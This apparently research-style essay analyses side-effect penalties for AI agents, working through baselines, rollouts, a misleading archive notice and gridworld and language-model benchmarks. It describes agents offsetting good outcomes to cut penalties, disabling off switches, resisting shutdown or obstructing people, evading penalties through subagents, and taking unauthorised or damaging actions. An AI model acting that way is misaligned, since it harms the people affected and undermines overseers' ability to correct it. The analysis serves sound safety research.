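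A second argument concerns subagents, which are agents that the first agent builds to act for it. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a subagent completely undermines any penalty that uses the stepwise baseline. With the initial inaction baseline, a subagent makes no difference, provided the deviation measure does not depend on the agent's own abilities. Attainable utility depends on those abilities, but the office's loss does not. The same reasoning applies when the agent influences people. If it talks a colleague into deleting the archive, the archive still exists in the baseline but not in the real world, whoever deleted it.

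If a measure depends on the agent's abilities, the agent can also lower its penalty by restricting its own later choices. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* attributes this fault to the measure, not the baseline.

### Undoing the task itself

If undoing its effects reduces an agent's penalty, the agent has a reason to undo good effects too. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 units for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. In the baseline, the vase breaks. Once the agent has saved the vase, the real world differs from the baseline for the rest of the episode unless the agent puts the vase back on the belt, which it can do and still keep the reward.

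They averaged the results over 20 random seeds. With the initial inaction baseline, the outcome depended on the deviation measure:

| Deviation measure | Each step needed to reach a state counts against it | Only whether a state is reachable counts |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of getting back to the baseline state | Put the vase back | Left it off |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Put the vase back | Left it off |
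| Relative reachability, any change | Put the vase back | Put the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes left it off | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, any change | Put the vase back | Not tested |

The two variants that left the vase alone did so because taking it off the belt is reversible. The agent could still break the vase later, so it had lost no options and had no penalty to avoid. If the penalty depends on distance, the agent is penalized because a world with a broken vase is a few steps further away than in the baseline. If the penalty counts any change, the agent is penalized simply because the vase is intact. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to training that probably had not converged.

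An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this test, where 1 means saving the vase and 0 means offsetting. The penalty therefore made the agent break a vase it would otherwise have saved. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best one for each variant. A smaller β could not have helped, because once the agent has collected its reward, no further reward remains to outweigh even a tiny penalty.

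Turner and colleagues ran a similar test with a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase. Attainable utility with the initial inaction baseline failed the test, as did relative reachability with the same baseline and a discount. Both agents put the vase back to stop the penalty from recurring. Applying the penalty only once, at the end, would not have saved the vase either, because the agent could have avoided the penalty by breaking the vase before the final step.

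When the task benefits people, offsetting can mean harming them. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths where it would have been without the cure.

Suppose, in the archive example, that somebody else has posted the misleading notice, so the colleague will delete the old copy with probability 0.6 if the agent does nothing. The agent's task is to warn her, which lowers the probability to 0.1. The agent receives 100 units at step 4 if the old copy survives. The designer uses an any-change measure and applies its penalty at every step.

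In half of all runs, the old copy survives only because of the warning. The agent collects its 100 units, but because the copy doesn't exist in the baseline, the agent incurs a penalty of 10 units per step from step 4 to step 10, or 70 in total. Suppose that at step 5 it tells the colleague the warning was a mistake, and this leads her to delete the copy at step 6 with probability 0.6. The agent then incurs a penalty of 20 units for steps 4 and 5, and an expected 4 units for each of the remaining five steps. Its expected total penalty falls from 70 to 40, and the office has an expected loss of 6 units.

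The reversal may also leave people worse off than if the agent had never warned anybody. Naiff and Goel point out that undoing an old change can do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that rely on it. For example, once the archive was safe, another colleague might have thrown away her own copies of the missing material. Naiff and Goel would still allow some short-term offsetting, such as a robot closing a door behind it.

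Penalizing only the office's losses would remove the incentive in this case, since saving an archive is not a loss. But that measure requires the designer to know already that the archive is worth keeping. Relative reachability doesn't require this knowledge, but its loss-only form can still lead to offsetting, as the vase experiment shows.

### Rewarding the agent while the task stays done

Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the baseline and changing the task reward. The designer rewards the agent at every step while the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. They accept that a task reward cannot list everything the agent should avoid, but think it reasonable to expect the reward to specify which effects are part of the task.

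This assumes that the task has a recognisable finished state, but Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have none. They also argue that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the finished state. An agent that earns reward for as long as the task stays done also has a reason to resist shutdown.

Another problem appears when a person wants to reverse the result. Suppose the agent receives w units at each step while the old copy exists. In the runs where the warning made the difference, it also incurs a penalty of 10 units per step, so it gains by keeping the copy if w is more than 10. It then has no reason to nudge the colleague into deleting it. But suppose that at step 7 she learns that the copy contains personal data that the office must erase. The agent still gains w − 10 units for every step it delays the deletion.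 Any reward large enough to stop the agent from nudging her (offsetting) therefore also gives it a reason to obstruct her (clinginess), unless obstruction is also penalized.

### Restarting the baseline after each reward

Krakovna's post suggests a different fix for cases where designers cannot change the reward in this way. Each time the agent receives a task reward, the baseline is reset to what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current state onward. After the agent saves the vase, the new baseline contains a whole vase, so the agent is now penalized for putting it back on the belt. This method assumes that rewards are sparse, with no small rewards for progress along the way, because each one would trigger a reset. It also needs inaction rollouts at every reset and at the end.

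This works well for the agent that warns the colleague. The baseline restarts at step 4 with the old copy intact, and the agent would lose an expected 6 units at each later step if it nudged her to delete it. If she decides to erase the copy for her own reasons, she does so in both worlds, so the agent gains nothing by stopping her.

It works badly for the agent that posts the misleading notice. If that agent receives its reward at step 1, when it posts the notice, the rollout immediately adds a penalty of 5 units, and the new baseline already includes the notice and its 0.6 chance of deletion. Correcting the notice at step 2 cannot remove that penalty. With an any-change measure, the correction would add another 5 units, because it makes deletion less likely than in the new baseline. The agent therefore loses its incentive to correct the mistake, and that incentive was what made this baseline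 attractive. If the reward arrives only at step 10, the incentive remains, so the repair depends on when the agent receives its reward.

### Computing one penalty at the outset

The designer can also simulate the agent's whole plan before it starts, simulate doing nothing, and penalize the agent once for the difference. Krakovna proposes this mainly because a penalty that depends on how many steps have passed complicates standard training methods. In the comments, she suggests picking a random number of steps, N, running both simulations for N steps and comparing the results. If N is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the average penalty is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 units for the notice and zero for a plan that includes the correction.

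This comparison ends the repeated penalties but not the offsetting. A plan to save the archive and then have it deleted still scores better than a plan to save it and leave it alone. The comparison also requires a complete model of the environment, as Krakovna notes, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing. If a colleague is involved, the designer must predict her response to every message the agent might send. An agent that plans afresh at each step may also drop the correction once its penalty can no longer change, because posting it would then only take time.

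### Exempting the consequences of success

Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting unsolved and suggest a new kind of baseline that uses a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent could undo its other effects but not anything caused by reaching its goal. If its goal were to rescue a vase, for example, it could not break the vase afterwards. They say that extending the idea to tasks without a distinct goal state remains an open problem.

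Arbital objects that exempting everything that follows from success allows too much. If an AI's task is to paint cars pink, people should be free to notice the new colour, but the exemption would also cover paint made of tiny machines that go on replicating. Telling the two apart seems to require judging which consequences are good, and a general penalty on change was supposed to avoid that.

The same difficulty arises with the archive notice. If the agent's goal is to post the notice, the colleague's decision to delete the archive is a consequence of achieving that goal. A rule against interfering with such consequences would stop the agent from posting the correction.

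### Tests since 2025

The vase experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and used simple agents in very small worlds. Nobody appears to have repeated them with language-model agents, which still often cause side effects. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), leading coding agents completed over 95.1% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing unintended harm.

Recent tests mostly use other comparisons. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) compares each action with a default action at the same step. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks whether the user authorised what the agent did. It covers 2,211 runs by 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of those runs included an unauthorised action with side effects. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. This kind of check needs no simulated world, but it would not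 detect the harm in the archive example if the user had authorised the notice.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) comes closest to applying a single penalty at the end. In its 365 tasks, a person falsely accuses an agent of a mistake, and some agents respond by damaging work that was correct. The test then replays a fixed set of later events on the final state and measures harm as the fraction that fail. This behaviour resembles offsetting, except that the agent is responding to an accusation rather than a penalty. If undoing the work restores the state from before the agent started, a penalty based on the initial inaction baseline would make the agent more willing to give in to the accusation.

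## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the designer replaces only the agent's last action with a noop and keeps everything the agent did earlier. At step 5 of the archive task, for example, the baseline world contains the notice from step 1 and whatever the colleague did about it at step 4.

According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged the world to suit them. The initial-inaction baseline assumes that processes under way at the start will arrange it that way if the agent leaves them alone. The stepwise baseline assumes that people keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does, and its stated aim is to allow for those responses.

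This comparison works well for the agent that warns a colleague about somebody else's misleading notice. Under an any-change measure that counts later effects, the agent is penalized 5 units once for the warning, so it has no motive for offsetting. If the colleague later decides to erase the copy because it contains personal data, she does so in both worlds, and the agent gains nothing by stopping her.

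### Effects that appear after the comparison

The misleading notice shows the weakness of comparing only one step ahead. As before, both worlds share their random draws, β is 1, and the measure counts only the office's losses. After step 1, the old copy exists with or without the notice, so the charge is 0. At step 4 the colleague may delete the copy, but the agent is idle, and the baseline for that step also has the notice up and the agent idle. The colleague makes the same decision in both worlds, so the charge is 0 again. The agent is therefore never charged for the notice, which causes the office an expected loss of 5 units.

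Krakovna and colleagues describe the same failure with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still whole at the first comparison, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too.

Attainable utility looks further ahead, but not always far enough. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ is the noop, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward of auxiliary kind i that the agent could collect if it took action a now and then pursued only i. Since the size of these rewards is arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale, which is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all i. The agent then receives

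R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ does the work of β. The scaling sets a natural ceiling on λ in their gridworlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can collect nothing of any kind, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is above 1, it never finishes.

This comparison can understate an action's effect because Qᵢ assumes the agent will pursue i from the next step onward. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is staying on. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the Q-values of acting and waiting are close, and the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1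 − γ), which is 250 for the γ of 0.996 in their experiments.

The same happens with the archive. If one auxiliary goal is to keep the old copy, an agent that has just posted the notice could still protect the copy by posting the correction. It can therefore still achieve this goal as well as if it had stayed silent, so the penalty is 0 even if it never posts the correction.

Attainable utility may also miss the deletion because it measures what the agent can do, not what the office can. In the comments on Vika's post, Alexander Turner wrote that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's own values. Similarly, an agent that only posts notices may have no use for an archive. The penalties below are therefore based on the office's loss.

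### Inaction rollouts and their length

An inaction rollout handles the delay by running both worlds forward while the agent does nothing. The designer compares the notice followed by k noops with k + 1 noops. One or two steps after the notice, the old copy still exists in both worlds, so the penalty is 0. Three steps after the notice, at step 4, the colleague has made her decision, and the penalty is 5 for this and any longer rollout.

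A designer who does not know how long colleagues take to react cannot know how long the rollout should be. Turner et al. ran their rollouts up to time step 9 and compared the two worlds at that step. They report that the length did not affect the results as long as it left room for the relevant events. Those events happen within a few steps in their gridworlds, but in an office somebody might clear out old files only once a quarter.

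A comparison at a single later step also misses anything that happens after it, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. They compare the worlds at every future step, with less weight on later ones. For a source of value x, such as the contents of the old copy, the rollout value of a state is

RVₓ(sₜ) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(sₜ₊ₖ)

where k runs from 0 upward without limit, sₜ₊ₖ is the state after k noops, and Vₓ is the value of that state according to x. The penalty is then

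d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = Σₓ wₓ · f(RVₓ(s′ₜ) − RVₓ(sₜ))

where wₓ is the weight on x, and f either keeps only losses or takes the absolute value. For the archive notice, the two worlds are the same for k = 0, 1 and 2 and differ by 5 units from then on, so the charge is

5 × (1 − γ)(γ³ + γ⁴ + …) = 5γ³

or about 4.85 units if γ is 0.99. The designer no longer has to choose a cut-off, but late harm now counts for less. If the colleague decided 100 steps after the notice, the charge would be only about 1.8 units for the same loss. An agent that can choose between wordings would then prefer one that leads her to delete the archive later.

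The formula adds up the value in each world over time before comparing the totals, so a later gain can cancel an early loss. An action that deprives staff of a shared calendar this week and gives them something equally valuable next week would incur almost no penalty. *(In)action rollouts* describes a stricter version, which compares the worlds at each future step and then adds up the differences.

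Uncertain decisions also cause a practical problem. Krakovna et al. calculate rollout values with a shortcut that assumes a deterministic environment. Their off-switch test was not deterministic, so they reported no results for the stepwise baseline on that test. The assumption also fails when a colleague deletes an archive with probability 0.6.

### Corrections that earn nothing

With a long enough rollout, the agent receives a penalty of 5 units when it posts the notice. The penalty is calculated as if the agent will do nothing afterwards, and no later action can reduce it. At step 2, the baseline is a world in which the notice is up and uncorrected, and posting the correction improves on it by 5 units. A loss-only measure does not reward this improvement, and an any-change measure penalizes it.

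| Comparison | Total for the notice alone | Total for the notice and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollout | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, two steps after each action, losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, two steps after each action, any change | 0 | 5 |
| Stepwise, three or more steps after each action, losses only | 5 | 5 |
| Stepwise, three or more steps after each action, any change | 5 | 10 |
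| Initial inaction, charged once at the end | 5 | 0 |

The third row shows that a rollout that is slightly too short can be worse than none. The correction comes one step closer to the colleague's decision than the notice, so a two-step rollout captures the correction's effect but misses the notice's. It therefore penalizes the agent for correcting her but not for misleading her.

With a loss-only measure, the agent has no preference either way, so it will skip the correction if posting it takes any time or reduces its reward. Suppose the colleague writes at step 3 to ask whether the new copy is complete. The stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, which Turner and colleagues count as an advantage, but here it means that the agent can ignore her question without penalty, whatever she does next.

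In their future-task work, Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent that has to leave a house to get to a store. The house contains a vase, which is still intact after the agent opens the door and goes outside. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind knocks the vase over and breaks it before the agent reaches the store. If it closes the door before going on, the vase stays intact.

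The agent is penalized only for opening the door, because the vase breaks in a rollout from just outside but not in one from indoors. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. In the version that Krakovna posted as Vika, strangers may come in through the open door. Any harm they do is a mediated consequence, but the agent has just as little reason to close the door.

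The same post's example of a self-driving car at a red light follows this pattern. Accelerating takes the car from state s₀ to s₁, where a pedestrian is crossing. If the car does nothing in s₁, it hits the pedestrian in s₂ and then moves to s₃. If it brakes in s₁, it reaches s₄, where it has stopped and can accelerate again to s₅.

The rollout from s₁ includes the collision, so the agent is penalized for it when it first accelerates, and braking later doesn't remove that penalty. Hitting the pedestrian is the default in s₁, so it adds no further penalty, but Krakovna expects that braking would probably add one.

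Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the low-impact proposal, said the example shows why a penalty must be based on some understanding of what it measures, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon that flies off the road is fine. Krakovna disagreed. She wanted the baseline to give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, large or small, and the deviation measure to give the pedestrian more weight.

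The archive supports her diagnosis, because a more accurate value for the old copy would not help. If the penalty for losing the copy were 1,000 units instead of 10, the agent would be penalized 500 for posting the notice and still gain nothing by correcting it. A penalty that large might stop the agent from posting the notice, but its task requires it.

### Paying early to restrict later choices

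Armstrong also commented that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own choices later.

His example is a robot that earns its reward by reaching a blue button, while one of its auxiliary goals is to reach a red one. As it walks, its distance from the red button changes, so it keeps incurring penalties for changes in attainable utility. Suppose the red button lies to the south and the robot, which was never going to move south, can prevent itself from doing so for a number of turns. It would then have to wait before it could reach the red button, however close it got, so walking past no longer changes how soon it could get there. It incurs one penalty for the restriction and then walks to the blue button without further penalty.

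This trick would not work with a measure of the office's loss, but something similar can happen with the archive. Suppose the agent can attach a timer to the notice that posts the correction automatically at step 2. The rollout then includes the correction, so the charge for the notice falls from 5 to 0. At step 1 the agent would give up to 5 units of reward for the timer. If it has already posted the notice without a timer, it would give up no reward at step 2 to post the same correction itself.

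A designer can use this by making repairs happen by default. An agent with the stepwise baseline has a reason to choose a door that closes by itself, though none to close a door behind it. It would also incur a 5-unit penalty for switching off the timer once the notice is up. The same calculation gives it a motive to restrain people in advance, such as by locking the archive before it posts the notice.

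*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains that an agent can defeat the stepwise baseline by creating a subagent and then taking only noops. The agent's actions then match the baseline, so its penalty drops to zero. Krakovna replied in the comments that a rollout from the moment of creation would include the subagent's later actions, and would therefore penalize creating the subagent if it achieved any of the auxiliary goals.

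*(In)action rollouts* argues that this does not close the loophole for attainable utility. Attainable utility values describe what the first agent could achieve if it switched to an auxiliary goal, but it never actually switches. The subagent can be ready to cancel any gain the agent would make by switching, and otherwise act almost without restriction. A colleague has no such arrangement with the agent, and the office's loss does not depend on what the agent could achieve, so a long enough rollout does capture her reaction to the notice.

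### Turner and colleagues' five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared the stepwise baseline with several alternatives in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
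- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- **Interference:** stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. The researchers also kept a separate performance score, which the agent could not observe, and subtracted 2 points from it for the side effect. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld. The agent without rollouts and the agent with no penalty learned by trial and error.

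| Penalty | Gridworlds failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise, any change, with rollouts | None |
| The same without rollouts | Correction |
| The same with rollouts, but losses only | Correction |
| The same with the initial inaction baseline | Offset |
| The same with the starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction, losses only | Correction, Offset |
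| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The result for relative reachability is weak evidence about the measure itself, because the tested version used a different baseline from the winning version and counted only losses, not all changes. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted any change.

The tests also favour the stepwise baseline in that none of them requires an agent to repair a harm it has set in motion. Offset tests only whether the agent leaves a good effect alone, so an agent that never undoes anything passes. A gridworld based on the door example would have tested whether the agent undoes what it did when it should.

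### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

For language-model agents, Overman and Bayati keep the comparison with a default action but replace the auxiliary goals with the opinions of other models. At each step, the main model has several possible actions, including a default action a₀ that the designer considers safe. A group of weaker models, the overseers, scores each action. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

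where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system then chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is the main model's own score for the action.

The designer sets a target rate of harm, α, and the system adjusts λ to meet it. After each action, the system receives a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α), where η controls the size of the adjustment. The system therefore becomes more cautious after a loss above α and less cautious after a loss below it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss is at most α in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that the default action causes no loss and that the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it.

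The test used 300 software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, each with a different amount of effort, and the highest-effort patch had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security flaw. The low-effort patch was the default. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch.

| How the system chose | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
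|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flawed patches close to its target, but it solved far fewer problems than the system with no penalty. With a target of 5%, it solved about half as many as that system, and only 2.3 percentage points more than the default alone. The choice of default had little effect on the rate of flawed patches. With a target of 10%, four ways of choosing it gave rates between 9.8% and 11.1%.

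The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. The default was the action with the fewest violations. In one game, agents with targets of 5%, 10% and 15% had violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an agent with no penalty. Caution reduced reward much less than in the first test, and the agent with the 15% target earned slightly more reward than the unpenalized agent.

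Neither test shows whether the method would register a person's later reaction. The method calculates the penalty without a rollout of later steps, so the penalty would reflect the colleague's decision only if an overseer predicted that decision from the notice. An overseer that could not check the new copy would have little reason to object.

The loss could include the deletion after it happens. Overman and Bayati extend their proof to losses that arrive up to D steps late, which adds at most D/n to the limit on the average loss after n actions. With a three-step delay and 300 actions, this adds at most one percentage point. But somebody would still have to trace the deletion back to the notice, and the higher λ would affect only later notices. Overman and Bayati say the method controls long-run rates and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

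The archive also violates the assumption that the default is harmless, because the colleague still deletes the old copy with probability 0.1 if the agent stays silent. Suppose the system faces many such archives, counts each deletion as a loss of 1 and has a target of 5%. Even if the agent always stays silent, the average loss is 10%, so λ keeps rising without bringing the rate down. The designer would have to exclude the deletions that would have happened anyway, but office records cannot show which ones those were.

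### An agent with empathy

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines the stepwise baseline with a reward for helping others. Its gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent's task is to reach a goal, and a side-effect penalty, which uses no rollouts, discourages it from smashing vats. An empathy term uses the values the agent has learned for itself to evaluate the trapped person's situation, and rewards actions that improve it.

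In one gridworld, the agent had to make a detour to reach the trapped person. It never rescued the person with the side-effect penalty alone, but did so 99.8% of the time with the empathy term added. In a gridworld with an empty vat in its way, the agent with both terms left the vat intact 99.2% of the time.

The other person in these gridworlds never moves, so the experiments do not test whether the agent would anticipate a reaction. The empathy term would probably not detect the problem with the archive notice either. It values the colleague's position by how well the agent itself could achieve each auxiliary goal from there if it chose optimally. An agent pursuing a goal that required the archive would not delete it, so the term would value the colleague's position as highly after the notice as before.

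## Finding consequences counted twice or not at all

If the agent posts the misleading notice and then corrects it, the initial inaction baseline gives a total penalty of 0 when the designer applies the penalty once, at the end. The stepwise baseline gives 0, 5 or 10, depending on the rollout and the deviation measure. The office's expected loss is the same in every case, so at least some of these totals mismeasure the harm. A designer can find the error by tracking the expected loss. We derive this check from the definitions. It isn't an established result about side-effect penalties, though reinforcement learning researchers use the same algebra for another purpose.

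### An accounting check

Let F(s) be the expected final loss if the agent does nothing from state s onward. In the archive example, F is 1 at the start and 6 once the notice is up. It is 10 after the colleague deletes the old copy and 0 after she decides to keep it.

F can change because the agent acts, or because events turn out better or worse than average. The signed stepwise charge measures the agent's part:

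cₜ = E[F(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] − F(sₜ)

E[…] is the average over everything that could happen next. F(sₜ) is already the average for an agent that does nothing now or later, so this is the stepwise comparison with a rollout that reaches the end. The rest of the change is a surprise, which comes from other people's choices and from chance:

eₜ = F(sₜ₊₁) − E[F(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ]

The average cancels when the two are added, leaving cₜ + eₜ = F(sₜ₊₁) − F(sₜ). Over a whole episode of T steps the intermediate values of F cancel too:

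F(s_T) − F(s₀) = Σ cₜ + Σ eₜ

F(s_T) is simply the loss that the office ends up with.

| What happens | Probability | Signed charges | Surprise | Change in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, then deletion | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Notice, no deletion | 0.4 | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| Notice and correction, then deletion | 0.1 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Notice and correction, no deletion | 0.9 | 5 − 5 = 0 | −1 | −1 |

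With the notice alone, the average change is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5. With the correction, it is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. The surprises average zero in both cases, so the signed charges account for the whole average change. The initial inaction baseline gives the same averages if the designer charges once and keeps the sign, so the two baselines differ on average only after the designer alters one of them.

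The 9 and the −1 are entries in the accounts, and a designer should not use them as penalties. A penalty of 9 after a deletion would punish the agent partly for the colleague's decision.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) uses this algebra to help agents learn. It splits an agent's total reward into its average reward, the effect of its actions (skill) and the effect of everything else (luck), which it treats as the moves of an imaginary player called nature. If the agent's usual policy is to do nothing and the only reward is minus the final loss, skill is minus the signed charge and luck is minus the surprise. In the archive example, "nature" is the colleague. To separate the colleague's choices from chance, a designer can record F more often. If a technician can sometimes recover deleted files, for instance, the designer should record F once after the colleague's decision and again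 after the recovery attempt.

The identity assumes that the designer's model is correct, that the rollouts reach the end, and that the state includes everything that affects the future. The last assumption is unrealistic when people are involved, since nobody can observe what the colleague intends. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) shows that a similar decomposition still works if the history of what the agent has observed replaces the state. The surprises then include new information. If the colleague writes at step 3 that she is about to clear out the archive, F jumps from 6 to nearly 10 before anything in the archive changes.

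### Why the accounts may not balance

The baselines differ in the archive example because the measures drop signs. A loss-only measure replaces the correction's −5 with 0, and an any-change measure replaces it with +5, giving the totals of 5 and 10. Keeping the sign would give the agent a reason to post the correction, but would also reward it for preventing losses it would not have caused. The agent could lock the archive at the start, which would lower F from 1 to 0 and gain it 1 unit for clinginess.

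A rollout that is too short leaves some consequences uncounted. With a two-step rollout, the charge for the notice is 0, but the office's loss still rises by 5 on average. When the designer subtracts the charges from the actual change, the remainder is 9 after a deletion and −1 otherwise. The remainders should average zero, because they should reflect only surprises, but they average 5.

A wrong model of how people behave can produce the same symptom. Suppose the model puts the chance of deletion after the notice at 0.4 when it is actually 0.6. It predicts a loss of 4, charges the agent 3 and leaves an average surprise of 2. The loss in each run is either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the designer would need about 24 runs for the average surprise to be twice its standard error.

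Those runs will not reveal an error that affects only the model's prediction of what happens without the notice. A model that puts the chance of an unprompted deletion at 0.3 also assigns a penalty of 3, but it predicts the loss after the notice correctly, so the surprises in those runs average zero. The error appears only in runs where the agent stays idle. In these, the model predicts a loss of 3 but the office loses 1 on average, so the surprises average −2. The designer therefore has to compare predicted and actual losses both with and without the notice.

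Old records may not supply the missing probability. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments. An observer who knows the results of both treatments wants to predict the AI's choice for patients taking a second drug that controls their blood pressure. Two models of the AI's beliefs fit all the data but lead to opposite choices. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the AI's preference for one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. These results concern AI systems, but an office has a similar problem when an agent posts a notice and colleagues have only ever seen notices written by people.

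Penalizing the same consequence again at every step also means that the total penalty no longer matches the average change in loss. Under the initial inaction baseline, the total is 35 units, which is 30 more than that average change.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to post a correction, so a designer may add a penalty for staying silent at step 2. This creates another double count, because either removing the notice or posting a correction would prevent the same increase of 5 units, and the penalties would total 10. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes this pattern in language-model agents whose failures require two bad steps. If the analyst varies one step and keeps the other bad, each step looks fully responsible, and the effects add up to about 2 for a failure that counts as 1. If the analyst instead resamples the other step, which usually makes it good, both effects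 are close to zero.

### The same loss charged to two people

The identity applies to one agent and treats everyone else as part of the world. Double counting can also arise when a designer calculates an effect for each participant. If the colleague is another AI agent, for example, she may have her own side-effect penalty.

With both the agent and the colleague present, the expected loss is 6. Without the agent it is 1, so the agent's effect is 5. Without the colleague, nobody would delete anything and the expected loss would be 0, so the colleague's effect is 6. The two effects add up to 11, nearly twice the loss, because 5 of the 6 units depend on both the agent and the colleague and are counted in both effects.

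The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among participants so that their shares add up to that total. If the participants join one at a time, each adds some amount to the loss. A participant's share is the average of that amount over every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | Added by the agent | Added by the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, then colleague | 0 | 6 |
| Colleague, then agent | 5 | 1 |
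| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The colleague bears the 1 unit that she would have caused alone, and they share the other 5 equally. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that only this kind of division meets. The shares add up to the total, a participant who contributes nothing gets no share, and equal contributors get equal shares. Each share also depends only on what that participant adds to each possible group, and never falls when those additions rise.

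The method was tested on a simulated hospital where an AI recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override it. In 600 failed treatments, the test found 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have changed the outcome. Each action's effect through the clinician's later decisions was calculated separately from its effect through the AI's, and the sum of the two differed from the combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect.

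The result depends on how the designer imagines a participant's absence. In another test by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model told two robots where to deliver objects. When the researchers changed which object one robot picked up, the language model gave a new delivery instruction. The method lets some participants respond to the change while the others repeat what they actually did. The language model's share of the effect was zero, because its new instruction changes nothing unless a robot follows it. In the archive case, the same method would assign all 5 extra units to the colleague and none to the agent that misled her.

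*the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on an effective altruism forum, warns against a similar mistake. It compares two ways of imagining one participant's absence. The others can act as they would have without that participant, or exactly as they did in reality. The post argues that only the first is correct. If a designer removes the notice from the baseline but keeps the colleague's actual decision, the archive is gone in the baseline too, so the agent's penalty is zero.

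Shapley shares also depend on how finely the designer divides people into participants. Suppose the office requires a manager to approve each deletion, and the probabilities stay the same. Three participants now share the 5 units, so the agent's share falls from 2.5 to about 1.7, even though the notice does as much damage as before. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay in favour of the method, gives a similar example, in which a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies.

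### Whether contributions should add up

People who defend simple counterfactual effects reply that nobody should add them together. The forum post describes a donor who gives $1 million to charities because two organisations influenced her. The charities would not have received the money if the donor or either organisation had been absent, so each of the three has an effect of $1 million. Their combined effect is also $1 million, because the charities would have lost the same amount if all three had been absent.

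On this view, dividing credit into shares also leads to bad decisions. In the post's example, someone's small contribution would make a project succeed and produce $1 billion of benefits. If the contribution costs $2 and is credited with a billionth of the benefits, or $1, it looks like a waste of money, even though withholding it would lose the whole $1 billion.

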